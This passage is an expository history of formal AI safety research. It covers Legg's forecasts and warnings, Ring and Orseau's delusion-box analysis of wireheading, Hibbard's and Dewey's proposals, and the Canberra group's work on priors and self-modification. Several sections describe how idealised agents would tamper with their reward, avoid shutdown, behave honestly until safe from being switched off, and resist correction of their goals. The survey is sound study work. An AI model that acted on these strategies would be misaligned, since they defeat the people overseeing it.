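During his doctorate, Legg also studied the limits of mathematical proof, arguing in *Is There an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (Legg, 2006) that mathematics has limited power to analyse prediction algorithms, and intelligent systems in general. For any predictor that a computer can run, there is a sequence of noughts and ones in which each digit is the opposite of the predictor's output. A program that generates this sequence needs only the predictor and a few extra instructions. A predictor that can learn every sequence up to a given complexity must therefore be about that complex itself.

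The next step uses a relative of Gödel's incompleteness theorem. Any consistent system of axioms has a complexity limit, and mathematicians cannot use the system to prove that a particular program exceeds it. A proof that a predictor is extremely powerful would also prove that it is extremely complex, so no such proof exists beyond that limit. Very powerful predictors exist, but nobody can discover them by proving that they work.

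Around 2006, Legg sketched a separate proof on his blog, which he thought would show that nobody could prove an AI friendly, meaning safe for people however intelligent it becomes. The sketch turned out not to be solid, according to Nintil's 2016 blog post *On the possible futility of friendly AI research*. In a summary by jsevillamol, a reader of that post, Legg argued that proving an AI both powerful and safe would require proving that it is powerful, which Gödel's theorem rules out. jsevillamol replied that mathematicians could assume the AI is powerful and prove only that if it is powerful, it is safe.

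The same reader doubted that anyone needs a proof, since people have no proof that their laptops won't burst into flames and trust them anyway. The post's author answered that engineers can design a bridge for one and a half times the expected load, but that a similar safety margin seems harder to build into a machine that might change its own goals. The conditional proof is a good answer to Legg's sketch, at least as jsevillamol summarised it, but someone still has to do the hard part, which is to find a machine for which the conditional is true.

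### Dating the concern

The blog sketch is the earliest sign that Legg was thinking about safety. It is second-hand evidence, and he could have tried to prove that friendliness is unprovable without being very worried about it. His doctoral thesis, *Machine super intelligence* (2008), is mostly about the theory of optimal agents. In the abstract, the last open issue he sets out to explore is the "big picture implications" of superintelligent machines and whether the topic deserves more study. The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, awarded him a $10,000 prize for his doctoral work.

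*Superintelligence FAQ*, an online introduction to the subject, quotes Legg's description of superintelligent AI as "something approaching absolute power". This description follows almost directly from his definition of intelligence, because a machine that can achieve nearly any goal in nearly any environment can also bring about outcomes that people are trying to prevent.

In his interview with Despres, Legg named the safety of advanced AI among his current interests. He wanted to make a significant contribution to it but thought the problem "very tricky" and was "not expecting much". The interview is undated but probably took place in 2008 or 2009, since Legg refers to his thesis and predicts that the public will notice the demand for machine learning around the middle of "the next decade", with an AI boom around 2020.

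Legg's earliest firmly dated warning comes from a talk he gave to about 50 people at Birkbeck College in London on 31 October 2009. *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020's* (Wood, 2009) describes the last slide. Legg assumed that in the early 2020s desktop computers would perform a thousand trillion operations a second, researchers would have powerful algorithms for deep belief networks (a type of neural network), and scientists would understand fairly well how the brain learns from reward. In this scenario, many groups would then work on brain-like AGI, and those with promising results would get access to supercomputers a thousand times faster, but there would still be "no practical theory of Friendly AI".

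AIXI played only a minor part in this scenario. Legg mentioned MC-AIXI, an approximation that had learned noughts and crosses and a simple version of Pac-Man, as a sign of progress. The danger came from fast computers, brain science and the slow pace of safety research. One reader of Wood was unconvinced, arguing that more intelligent people are normally more "good" and that a superintelligent machine would probably see humans as its stupid parents. That may be a fair observation about people, but Legg's definition of intelligence doesn't support extending it to machines.

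On this evidence, Legg studied Solomonoff's theory about ten years before his first recorded interest in safety and more than twelve years before his first dated warning. He may have worried earlier without writing it down. He had also believed since 2001, because of Kurzweil's book, that superhuman machines were coming.

### The 2011 answers

In June 2011, seven months after the founding of DeepMind, Kruel published Legg's answers to his questions about AI risk. Asked how likely badly made AI was to cause human extinction, Legg replied that extinction would probably happen eventually and that technology would likely play a part. He put the chance of extinction within about a year of human-level AI at "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%," and added that he didn't think anybody had a good estimate. This range applies only if the AI is badly made, so it is not an estimate of the overall chance that AI will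 kill everyone. He considered prolonged suffering quite unlikely, because a superintelligent machine that decided to get rid of people would do it efficiently.

Legg called AI his "number 1 risk for this century", with an engineered pathogen close behind. He was less sure than Schmidhuber about sudden self-improvement. He thought the people who understood a human-level machine would probably make it significantly superhuman before it started to improve itself. Self-improvement might then be very fast, or it might be impossible, since even the best algorithms could gain less and less from extra computing power.

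In his answer to Kruel, Legg gave human-level AI a 10% chance of arriving by 2018, 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050, provided no global catastrophe halted progress. In December 2011 he described his forecast on his blog as a log-normal distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long tail of late dates, with its peak at 2025 and its mean at 2028. If the curve starts in 2011, it implies a 90% chance by about 2036, roughly 14 years earlier than the date he gave Kruel. He also expected an "impressive proto-AGI" within eight years, with basic vision, hearing, movement and language, nearly all of it learned. Readers later pointed to Gato, which DeepMind presented in 2022, as roughly what he had described.

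### Still 2028

In 2023 and 2024, Legg repeated the 50% forecast for 2028. In September 2026 he was still "comfortable" with it and thought it was too early to declare that AGI had arrived, according to CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports*.

Legg now defines the target of his forecast more exactly. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* reports that by minimal AGI he means an agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. Full AGI, which he expects three to six years later, would also cover exceptional achievements, such as new scientific theories. In 2011 he complained that "human level" was a vague term, so it is hard to tell which of the two he was forecasting then.

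If the probability is spread evenly between 2018 and 2028, Legg's 2011 estimates for those years imply a 42% chance of human-level AI by 2026. In his view it hasn't arrived, which leaves 8 of the remaining 58 percentage points for the last two years, or about a one in seven chance by 2028. To still say 50% for 2028, he must have become much more confident that human-level AI is close, even if he defines it the same way.

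His proposed test has changed too. Legg and Hutter wanted a measure free of human bias and suspected that people might not score very highly on it. Legg now suggests testing a machine on the full range of typical human cognitive tasks. It would pass if teams of people with full access to the system then searched for months and found no weak points. This test is more practical because it doesn't require summing over infinitely many environments, but it is much closer to the human-centred tests he once thought inadequate for machines.

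### Building what he feared

Legg met Demis Hassabis at University College London in 2009, and the two founded DeepMind with Mustafa Suleyman in November 2010. Google bought the company in 2014 after promising to set up an ethics board. By 2017 it had about 400 employees. NZEdge's *In the Head of AI Scientist Shane Legg* reports that he spent much of his time hiring and choosing research directions, and that he also led the company's safety work, which had recently included a "big red button" for stopping misbehaving machines. In 2023 he signed a public statement on the risk of human extinction from AI.

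An obvious criticism is that Legg helped speed up the technology he feared. By the time he ranked AI as the century's greatest risk, he had already co-founded a company to build it, and he went on to recruit its researchers. He also told Kruel that an arms race might result if large companies or governments secretly began to panic. DeepMind's success may have given its rivals a reason to hurry. Legg had wanted to build AGI all along. When Despres asked what he would love to accomplish before he died, he answered, "Invent a powerful AGI and have it make the world a much better place."

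Legg came closest to a defence when he answered a question that Kruel also asked Schmidhuber, whether provable friendliness should come before AGI. He called this "a bit of a chicken and egg issue". He thought some theoretical questions were worth studying, but that an abstract analysis of safety would be "very shaky" because nobody agreed on what intelligence was or how a human-level AI would work. A reader objected that people can try to understand AGI without trying to build it, by studying a class of designs and checking that it is safe before exploring it. The objection is reasonable, but it assumes that researchers can learn enough about such designs on paper.

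The Halloween scenario suggests a better defence. If many groups were going to build AGI anyway, one more would add little danger, and a founder who worried about safety could influence how his own group built it. This argument weakens as DeepMind gets further ahead, because a leading laboratory sets the pace for the others.

According to ITPro Today, Legg said in 2024 that for a long time people wouldn't work on AGI safety because they thought AGI was a hundred years away. If so, rapid progress brought more people to the problem but left them less time to solve it. In September 2026, while launching a DeepMind institute for public discussion of AGI, he warned that AI must not advance faster than safety controls. Dario Amodei, head of the rival company Anthropic, had just called for a slower release of the most advanced models. CNA reports that Legg called the proposal "interesting directionally"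 and "worth considering", which is not a promise to slow down.

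## The delusion box and wireheading, 2011 to 2012

In AI, wireheading means getting high reward by interfering with the reward signal instead of doing the task. The cleaning robot would be wireheading if it set off the dust sensor in its bin without picking up any dust. The name comes from experiments like the one in 1954 in which the psychologists James Olds and Peter Milner ran a wire into the reward centre of a rat's brain and let the rat send current through it by pushing a bar.

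Eliezer Yudkowsky expected this of AIXI before anyone had modelled it formally. According to LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI, he argued on a mailing list that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel, so its users could not use rewards to train it to do what they wanted. In a popular version of the argument, AIXI gets rid of the humans and puts a brick on the reward button. The conclusion follows naturally from an equation that contains only the reward number. But the informal argument does not settle how sure an agent must be that the interference will work, or whether agents that pursue something other than reward would also interfere.

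Mark Ring, then at IDSIA, and Laurent Orseau, at AgroParisTech, took up both questions. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), they gave four AIXI-like agents the means to falsify their own inputs and worked out which would do so. This paper and a companion paper on self-modification won them the Solomonoff AGI Theory Prize in 2011. In a 2013 interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*, Orseau said his goal was a practical theory of artificial general intelligence.

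### A box between the world and the agent

Ring and Orseau split the environment into two parts. The inner environment is the world in which the task takes place, such as the flat, the dust and the bin. The delusion box sits between the inner environment and the agent. In every cycle the agent sends out an action with two components, an ordinary move for the inner environment and a program for the box. The inner environment responds with an observation, the box runs the program on it, and the agent receives the result:

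$$o_t = d_t(o^e_t)$$

Here $o^e_t$ is what the inner environment sent in cycle $t$, $d_t$ is the program the agent chose, and $o_t$ is what the agent perceives. At the start, the program passes everything on unchanged. The inner environment has no access to the program, so nothing in the flat reacts to it.

The delusion box is hypothetical and stands for any shortcut by which an agent could change its own inputs, such as reprogramming the hardware that delivers its reward. The agent doesn't know at first that the box exists or that its actions have two components, but Ring and Orseau assume that it has explored enough to give the box a high probability. AIXI does not always explore that much, as the example of the robot that never left the kitchen showed.

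All four agents plan the way AIXI does. They differ in their utility functions, which score each history of actions and observations, and in how much weight they give to future cycles.

| Agent | What raises its utility | Weight on future cycles | Does it use the box? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | A high reward in its input | Equal, up to a fixed horizon | Yes |
| Goal-seeking | Inputs that satisfy a goal, once | Halves with each cycle | Yes |
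| Prediction-seeking | A correct prediction of its next input | Equal, up to a fixed horizon | Yes |
| Knowledge-seeking | Inputs that rule out hypotheses about the environment | Only one cycle, in the distant future | Not consistently |

### How sure the reward-seeking agent has to be

Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1. Let $p$ be the probability the agent assigns to the box existing, and let $r$ be the reward per cycle it expects if the box exists and it leaves the box alone.

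If the agent programs the box to show a reward of 1, it gets 1 with probability $p$. In the worst case it gets nothing when there is no box, so using the box is worth at least $p$. If the agent doesn't use the box, it gets $r$ with probability $p$. In the best case it gets 1 when there is no box, so abstaining is worth at most $pr + (1-p)$. The agent is therefore certain to use the box once

$$p > pr + 1 - p,\quad\text{that is,}\quad p > \frac{1}{2-r}.$$

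If the robot expects 0.5 from honest cleaning, the threshold is 1/1.5, or about 0.67. If it expects 0.9, the threshold is 1/1.1, or about 0.91. The table compares two such robots that both give the box a probability of 0.8.

| Expected honest reward $r$ | Threshold $1/(2-r)$ | Using the box is worth at least | Abstaining is worth at most | Result at $p = 0.8$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.8 | 0.6 | The robot uses the box |
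| 0.9 | 0.91 | 0.8 | 0.92 | The inequality does not settle it |

A robot that gets a higher honest reward $r$ needs more evidence before it chooses the box, because it has less to gain. But an owner can't keep the robot honest by raising $r$ to a value below the maximum of 1. Once the robot is certain that the box gives a reward of 1, it will choose the box over any smaller honest reward.

The formula also favors the honest option, because it rests on the worst assumptions about the box and the best about abstaining. If instructions to a box do nothing when no box exists, the robot can send them and sweep in the same cycle. It then gets 1 if the box is there and its usual reward if it isn't, which beats plain sweeping at any probability above zero that the box exists. The agent therefore turns to the box by the threshold at the latest, and may do so much earlier.

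Ring and Orseau add that Schmidhuber's Gödel machine would not prevent this. If its utility function counts only reward, it would also prove that using the box is the better choice.

### Goals, predictions and knowledge

Giving the agent a goal instead of a reward does not avoid the problem. Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent also uses the box, because its goal is a condition on what it observes. Suppose the goal is a camera picture of a spotless floor. Sweeping takes ten cycles, while the box can produce a convincing sequence of pictures in two. Since the weight halves with each cycle, sweeping is worth at most $2^{-10}$ and the box at least $p \cdot 2^{-2}$. The robot uses the box once $p$ exceeds $2^{-8}$, or 1 in 256. If sweeping took longer, the robot would need even less evidence before using the box.

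The prediction-seeking agent gains utility whenever it correctly predicts its next input. Each wrong prediction rules out at least half the weight of the programs that had fitted the data so far, so the agent may make about 1,000 errors while learning a world whose program is 1,000 bits long. It makes hardly any when predicting a box that prints only zeros. Once environments with a box hold more than half of the remaining weight, the agent programs the box to print something predictable and stops receiving the real observations.

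The knowledge-seeking agent tries to reduce the total weight of the programs that still fit its history, so the box is of little use to it. For example, the cleaning robot's programs A and B have weights of 1/8 and 1/32, which add up to 5/32. If the robot visits the hall and finds nothing, it discards B, and 4/32 remains. If it finds four loads, it discards A, and only 1/32 remains. If it programs the box to show a fixed picture and a fixed number, it learns nothing about the flat because it chose the display itself, so it can't discard either program and the full 5/32 remains.

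Ring and Orseau claim only that this agent will not use the box "consistently", so it could still use the box occasionally, perhaps to find out what it does. Their argument covers only an optimal version that already knows the true environment, though they expect the learning version to behave similarly.

They conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence. It is the only one of the four whose utility depends on the inner environment, so it behaves as its designers specified. But the specification doesn't include anything people want. A cleaning robot that valued only information would have no reason to sweep up dust whose position it could already predict, and it might empty its bin onto the carpet to learn where the dust would land.

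Ring and Orseau call these results "statements" supported by "arguments", not theorems with proofs, although they give proofs where they can. The calculation for the reward-seeking agent is close to a proof if one accepts its assumptions, but the claims about learning agents rest more on plausibility.

### When the world can rewrite the agent

So far the agents have nothing to lose by using the box, because nothing can damage them. In the companion paper, Orseau and Ring let agents rewrite their own code, which the environment could read but not change. An agent could then make itself unable to pursue its aim, and in this sense it became mortal.

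LessWrong's *Simpleton Gambit* describes the test they devised for such agents. The environment offers the agent more reward than it could get any other way if it turns itself into a simpleton that can take only one default action. An agent that maximises utility accepts. This is the best choice if the offer is real, but if the agent is mistaken, it gets very little and can no longer do anything about it.

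Everitt (2016) concluded in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* that self-modification is harmless if and only if the agent anticipates the consequences of the change and judges the future by its current utility function.

In the second half of the delusion paper, the environment can both read and modify the agent's code. Ring and Orseau define a survival agent, whose utility is 1 in each cycle where its original code is intact and 0 otherwise. They compare it with a reward-seeking agent that has a delusion box. In the simple case they consider, either the agent's original code runs or the environment has replaced it with a simpleton program that always sets the box to show a reward of 0.

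As long as its original code runs, the optimal agent sets the box to 1 and gets full reward. Once the simpleton runs, the reward is 0. The survival agent also scores 1 in exactly the cycles in which its code is intact. Because the two agents have identical utilities and look equally far ahead, they behave identically. Once the cleaning robot controls its own reward, only somebody who switches it off or changes its program can lower that reward.

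This agent needs to falsify only its reward, so it still receives its other observations. Ring and Orseau point out that, unlike a human drug user, it loses neither its ability to reason nor its view of the world. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to replace their real inputs, so they can no longer observe the world. Ring and Orseau suggest that a goal-seeking agent might first find a safe state in which to use the box, for example by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating.

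Survival matters to the reward-seeking agent only because the simpleton sets the box to 0. If the simpleton left the box showing 1, the agent would get full reward with or without its code and have no reason to defend itself. In the gambit, the agent gives up its ability to act for the sake of reward. Whether such an agent protects itself depends on what reward it expects after the change. Ring and Orseau say that the optimal agent can behave exactly like a survival agent "under reasonable circumstances", and a replacement that receives low reward is one of those circumstances.

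A survival agent isn't always good at surviving, either. In one of their examples, the environment deletes the agent's code for one cycle whenever the agent takes a particular action, then restores it. Once the agent believes this rule firmly enough, it never takes that action again. If the rule later changes, the agent won't find out, even if the action has become the safest one.

### Agents made of the same stuff as their world

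In the 2011 papers, an infinitely fast computer outside the world still runs the agent's code. Orseau and Ring removed that computer in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (2012). They started from Legg's measure of intelligence, which ignores how much computation an agent needs, and from the computer scientist Stuart Russell's bounded optimality, under which the ideal agent is the best program that a given machine can run. Both keep the agent separate from its environment.

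They first moved the agent's code and memory into the environment. The agent proposes its next program, but the environment determines which program it gets. This change alone rules out a best reward-seeking agent. For every agent, there is an environment that always gives it a reward of 0 and every other agent a reward of 1, so no agent can do as well as all others in every environment, even in the long run.

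Next they let the environment compute the agent. Nothing then separates actions from observations, since both are just changes in a shared memory. The value of a starting program becomes

$$V(\pi_{<t})=\sum_{\pi_t}\rho(\pi_t\mid\pi_{<t})\,\bigl[\gamma_t\,u(\pi_{1:t})+V(\pi_{1:t})\bigr]$$

where $\pi_t$ is the content of the agent's part of the memory at time $t$. The term $\rho$ is the probability that the world turns the earlier contents into this one, $u$ scores the whole sequence so far, and $\gamma_t$ is the weight given to time $t$. The best agent is the starting program with the highest value among those short enough for the programmers to write.

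Orseau and Ring illustrate this with the Game of Life, a grid in which each cell lives or dies according to how many of its neighbours are alive. The agent is a square of cells with a pattern inside it called the "heart", and the utility is 1 while the heart exists. Moving patterns called gliders can come in from outside and destroy the heart, so the best starting pattern for the agent is the one whose heart is expected to last longest. Such a pattern might have to dodge the gliders, and to do that well it might have to learn.

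The agent need not contain the utility function. The programmers use it to compare starting programs, and then the world runs on its own. Wireheading still depends on what the function scores. If $u$ depends only on the agent's own patch of memory, the best starting program may be one that fills the patch with whatever scores highest and guards it. The framework also allows $u$ to score the whole world, for instance by counting the live cells in the entire grid, and then a false record in the agent's memory does not raise the score.

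The equation doesn't help anyone build such an agent yet. Orseau and Ring admit that "we greatly lack insight into" $\rho$, the rules of the agent's universe. A companion paper from 2012 examined agents whose memories the environment can alter, and the pair won another award, for best idea, at that year's conference on artificial general intelligence. Alignment researchers soon used the framework. *Problems of self reference in self improving space time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) applied a similar model to agents that approve a change to themselves only if they can find a suitable proof about it.

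### Learning what to value, and valuing a model

Daniel Dewey's paper on value learning appeared in the same year as the delusion box, so it responds to the same problem rather than to Ring and Orseau specifically. Dewey argued that a reward-maximiser will pursue the reward itself rather than the human goals behind it. He proposed instead an agent that keeps many candidate utility functions and treats its experience as evidence about which is right.

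Suppose the robot gives a probability of 0.9 to "the owner wants clean floors" and 0.1 to "the owner wants the sensor to go off". Cleaning scores 1 under the first hypothesis and, say, 0.6 under the second, for a weighted average of 0.96. Triggering the sensor by hand scores 0 and 1, for a weighted average of 0.1. The robot cleans because it treats the sensor as evidence about what the owner wants.

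The agent's behavior then depends on the rule that turns experience into probabilities for the candidate utility functions, and someone has to supply that rule. The delusion box also exposes a gap, because Dewey's agent judges each possible future by the probabilities it would assign after living through that future. A robot that controls its inputs could feed itself evidence that its owner wants something very easy, and then do it. Value learning avoids the crude version of wireheading but needs some way to protect the evidence from tampering.

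Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, defined utility on the agent's model of the world. The agent infers this model from its observations, and the utility function scores what happens in it. A cleaning robot of this kind would predict that reprogramming its camera to show a clean floor would leave the dust in place, so the false image would not raise its score. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2013) recalls that his 2012 paper gave examples of agents that do not choose to delude themselves.

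Hibbard supports the idea with his own case. He writes that he does not become a methamphetamine addict because he predicts, from his model of the world, that addiction would make him stop caring about his health and his wife, and he cares about both now. *Universal agents and utility functions*, an online overview, reports his related result that an agent starting with the optimal policy will not change it if it may do so only for a strict improvement.

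Hibbard also thinks the box exactly matches the rat experiment only when the agent receives rewards. The goal-seeking agent has no reward signal, so whether it is wireheading depends on accepting the box as the right generalisation of that experiment.

Such an agent needs an accurate model. Hibbard replies that agents with bad models will fail in much simpler ways, as he would if he mistook a pistol for a hair dryer and tried to dry his hair with it. That is true of gross errors, but an agent is more worrying if its model is good enough for almost everything and slightly wrong about the thing it is supposed to care about. Its designers write the utility function before the agent has learned its model, so they have to describe "dust" well enough for the agent to pick out the right part of a model nobody has seen yet. A robot that instead picked out "dust the camera can see" would sweep the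 dust under the sofa, even if it was competent in every other respect.

Even so, Hibbard's proposal addresses the cause of the problem better than the knowledge-seeking agent does. The first three agents use the box because their utility depends only on their inputs. Hibbard removes that restriction and still lets people choose the goal. He later proposed, in *Self-Modeling Agents and Reward Generator Corruption*, to stop agents from corrupting the source of their rewards by having them learn models of how they calculate future value.

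### Would hacking the reward kill AIXI?

Hutter had considered the problem before Ring and Orseau. His warning about manipulated and threatened teachers dates from 2003, and in his 2005 book he added that AIXI may hack directly into its reward feedback. He thought AIXI would probably resist, because hacking was unlikely to help it survive in the long term. He compared this to most people avoiding hard drugs. In 2012 he still guessed that AIXI would probably not hack its reward, because it would then die and collect little lifetime reward.

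Whether Hutter's guess is right depends on how long a hacked agent keeps running. Suppose the robot has 1,000 cycles to live and earns a reward of 0.5 per cycle by cleaning, for a total of 500. If it hacks its reward, it earns 1 per cycle until its owner switches it off. Hacking earns more only if the robot keeps running for more than 500 cycles, or more than 900 if cleaning earns 0.9 per cycle. Hutter is right if the owner checks every day and so switches the robot off before then.

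But the robot could also clean honestly for 100 cycles while making sure that nobody can switch it off, and then hack its reward for the remaining 900. It would collect 50 + 900 = 950, nearly twice the honest total. The comparison with drugs fails here because Ring and Orseau's reward-seeking agent can still see and plan after it has taken over its reward. Hutter's argument is therefore reassuring only if the agent can never make itself safe from being switched off. Otherwise, fear of death would only delay the hack until the agent was safe, and its behaviour in the meantime would give people no warning.

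AIXI also cannot represent the destruction of its own program, only a future in which the rewards stop. Orseau and Ring warn that an agent may take great risks if it doesn't recognise that something could alter its computer or memory. An AIXI that had never seen rewards stop might not expect hacking to end them.

Yudkowsky wrote that Hutter had realised, after discussions with Yudkowsky's institute, that AIXI would kill its users and seize its reward button. When a forum reader asked Hutter about this, he denied saying so and called these "mainly open questions". Yudkowsky allowed that he might have misremembered, but he recalled Hutter proposing a variant of AIXI that optimised almost entirely for the next few seconds, so it would keep pressing its button as long as it expected no interruption. Such an agent would have little reason to spend 100 cycles on its own security, but it would also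 be useless for any task that takes longer than a few seconds.

### Ring's years in Alberta

Ring came to AIXI from mainstream reinforcement learning. His doctoral dissertation at the University of Texas at Austin, *Continual Learning in Reinforcement Environments* (Ring, 1994), is about agents that keep building more complicated skills on the ones they already have, with no final goal. The Alberta school has a similar interest in agents that never stop learning.

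Ring also worked at the University of Alberta. In *Toward a Formal Framework for Continual Learning* (2005), he gives the university as his address and thanks Richard Sutton and David Silver, who later led DeepMind's work on Go. That same year, Ring and Sutton published a paper with two other colleagues on how predictions can help an agent generalise.

Ring's 2005 framework already resembles Hutter's in one respect. It drops the usual assumption that the world has recurring states and describes the world by how an agent's whole history relates to its possible futures. The agent picks the policy with the highest expected reward over those futures. Where Hutter used a universal prior, Ring proposed that the agent estimate the probabilities by fitting a model to its history and refitting it as new data came in, which a real computer can do.

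By 2011 Ring was at IDSIA and writing with Orseau. On his home page in 2016, he called their papers "very interesting work" on the safety of infinitely powerful AI and of somewhat less powerful AI. But he said his research had a single focus, continual learning, and by then he was running Cogitai, a start-up devoted to it.

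## Everitt, Leike and the Canberra group, 2014 to 2018

Ring and Orseau worked out which agents would use a delusion box. Hutter's group at the Australian National University in Canberra then looked for agents that could control their own rewards but would have no reason to. Tom Everitt, one of Hutter's doctoral students, took part in most of this work. Jan Leike, another doctoral student, began with the more basic question of whether AIXI is as good an agent as its theorems suggest.

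### A prior that keeps the robot in the kitchen

The choice of universal machine has little effect on a pure predictor, but Leike and Hutter (2015) showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that it can have a large effect on AIXI.

Their main example is the "dogmatic prior". Take any computable policy, such as staying in the kitchen for ever. Then imagine a world that looks normal as long as the agent follows this policy, but gives a reward of 0 for ever after the first departure from it. The dogmatic prior mixes this world with the ordinary universal prior:

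$$\xi'=\tfrac{1}{2}\,\nu+\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi$$

Here $\nu$ is the punishing world, $\xi$ is the ordinary mixture of all computable worlds, and $\varepsilon$ is a small number. While the robot stays in the kitchen, $\nu$ and $\xi$ predict the same observations and rewards, so the probability of the punishing world remains $1/(1+\varepsilon)$ however long it stays. If values run from 0 to 1, leaving the kitchen is worth at most $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$. The robot therefore stays as long as it expects the kitchen to be worth more than $\varepsilon$.

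With $\varepsilon=0.01$, the robot is 99% sure that leaving the kitchen would end all reward. If the kitchen gives a reward of 0.1 and the hall would give 1, the robot stays in the kitchen and never learns that the hall is better. The change to the universal machine that causes this is small by the usual standard, since the new machine can run any program written for the old one with about seven extra bits. The same change would cause a predictor to make only a few more errors, but this robot loses nine tenths of the reward it could have had.

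Leike and Hutter also built an "indifference prior" for an AIXI that lives for $m$ cycles. Their machine reads $m$ random bits and uses them as a key to flip some of the agent's actions before the environment receives them. Every key has the same weight, so choosing the hall is as likely to take the robot to the kitchen as to the hall. All policies then look equally good, and the robot's behaviour depends only on how it breaks ties. Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), adds a "Gödel prior" that stops the cut-down, computable version of AIXI from taking any action.

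These priors undermine the claims that AIXI is optimal. AIXI gets the top score on the Legg-Hutter measure only if the same universal machine defines both its prior and the test. If the machines differ, AIXI's score can be arbitrarily close to the minimum, and a policy of doing nothing can score close to the maximum. Hutter had also proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in some. But Leike and Hutter proved that every policy is Pareto optimal, because wherever two policies first act differently, one can define an environment that rewards one choice for ever and punishes the other. They concluded that AIXI is a "relative theory" of intelligence.

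Nobody would deliberately give a robot a dogmatic prior, and Leike and Hutter call the universal Turing machines behind their examples unnatural. But it is hard to define a natural one. They could require that a short program be enough to translate between the chosen machine and some reference machine, but then someone has to choose the reference machine.

More exploration helps, but it has its own dangers. In a 2013 thesis at the same university, Tor Lattimore designed an agent that explores enough for its average performance to approach the optimum in every computable environment. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* recommends Thompson sampling, in which an agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its beliefs and acts on it. But Lattimore's agent takes actions that it expects to greatly reduce its reward. An agent can also meet his standard by falling into a trap, since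 a robot that has fallen down the stairs soon does as well as any robot could from there.

Leike and Hutter wrote this paper about optimality and did not apply their results to alignment. The group did address alignment in the three papers it presented at the 2016 conference on artificial general intelligence.

### Three ways to value a changed self

Everitt, Daniel Filan, Mayank Daswani and Hutter studied agents that can rewrite themselves. Their paper grew out of a workshop in the MIRIx series, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute supported. In their running example, a chess program plays through a buggy text interface. The program can type a certain command to replace its utility function with one that always returns 1.

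Whether the program types the command depends on how it values its future. A hedonistic agent judges each future moment by the utility function it will have at that moment. An ignorant agent uses its present utility function but assumes that its present policy will go on choosing its actions, whatever it does to itself. A realistic agent also uses its present utility function, but it predicts the actions that its changed self would take. The value of an action is, for each of them,

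$$Q^{\mathrm{he}}=\mathbb{E}[u_{t+1}+\gamma V^{\pi}],\qquad Q^{\mathrm{ig}}=\mathbb{E}[u_t+\gamma V_t^{\pi}],\qquad Q^{\mathrm{re}}=\mathbb{E}[u_t+\gamma V_t^{\pi_{t+1}}]$$

where $u_t$ is the present utility function, $u_{t+1}$ is the one that the action leaves in place, $\gamma$ is the weight on the future, and $V$ is the value of what follows. The symbols $\pi$ and $\pi_{t+1}$ stand for the present policy and the changed one.

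Suppose the cleaning robot has ten cycles left and scores 0.5 per cycle by sweeping. It can rewrite its utility function to always return 1, after which it would stand still. Without discounting, the three agents would compare the following totals.

| Agent | Keeps its utility function | Rewrites it | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 5 | 10 | Rewrites |
| Ignorant | 5 | 5, because it assumes it will go on sweeping | Either |
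| Realistic | 5 | 0, because it knows it will stand still | Keeps |

The ignorant agent may be the most worrying of the three for an engineer, because it could damage itself by accident. The hedonistic agent might end up seeking only to survive and keep receiving its score, or it might be indifferent to whether people switch it off.

Everitt and his colleagues proved that if the realistic agent's first policy is optimal, every policy it later adopts will be just as good by the original utility function. Hibbard's earlier result, in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), was weaker. Under his rule, an agent changes itself only for a strict improvement, so even an ignorant agent stays as it is, because it sees a tie between modifying itself and not. The 2016 theorem holds however the agent breaks ties. It also means designers don't have to penalize self-modification, so a realistic agent can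 still make its own code faster.

The drawback is that a realistic agent protects whatever utility function it starts with. If the designers made a mistake in that function, the agent will resist correction. If it is supposed to learn its goal over time, it may switch off the learning, because a future self with a different goal would serve the current one less well. It may also remove its own exploration, because exploring usually lowers expected utility, even though exploration is what an agent with a bad prior needs most.

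The theorem also covers only changes to the utility function. The chess program could leave its utility function alone and tamper with the chessboard program that reports the result. Everitt and Hutter addressed this problem, called wireheading, in a companion paper.

### Reward as evidence about what people want

Hibbard's solution to wireheading requires someone to write down a utility function over states of the world, which is hard for a goal like making people happy. Ordinary rewards are much easier to give. In *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt and Hutter (2016) tried to combine the two approaches by letting the agent use rewards as evidence about a hidden utility function.

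In their model the agent's action produces a state $s$ of the world. A person with the true utility function $u^*$ looks at the state and gives an inner reward, $\check r=u^*(s)$. The agent never sees this inner reward. It sees

$$r=d_s(\check r)$$

where $d_s$ is the self-delusion function, which describes what the agent's sensors do to the reward in that state. With intact sensors $d_s$ changes nothing, so $r=\check r$. If the agent has rewired a sensor to report 1, $d_s$ returns 1 whatever the person thinks. Ring and Orseau's delusion box altered observations in the same way, but here a person's judgement lies behind the signal.

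Learning the utility function from the reward $r$ isn't enough to prevent wireheading. Everitt and Hutter imagine a chess program that can either reach a neutral position or lose. It considers two utility functions. Losing scores −1 under the true one, which it gives a probability of 2/3, and 1 under the other, which it gives a probability of 1/3. Both score the neutral position as 0, so the program should avoid losing. But it can also plan to lose and set its sensor to report a reward of 1. A reward of 1 after a loss fits only the second utility function, so under this plan the program would become certain that its owner wants it to lose, and it values the plan at 1. Dewey's value learner has the same flaw.

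Everitt and Hutter close the gap by comparing two probabilities. The first, $B(r\mid s)$, is the probability that the agent will see the reward $r$ in state $s$, allowing for any tampering. The second, $C(r\mid s)$, is the probability that the true utility function gives that state the value $r$, given the agent's beliefs about utility functions. The two agree when the sensors are intact. The consistency condition allows an action only if the two probabilities agree in every state the action might lead to.

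| Plan | Reward the program expects to see ($B$) | Reward its beliefs about the goal imply ($C$) | Value | Allowed? |
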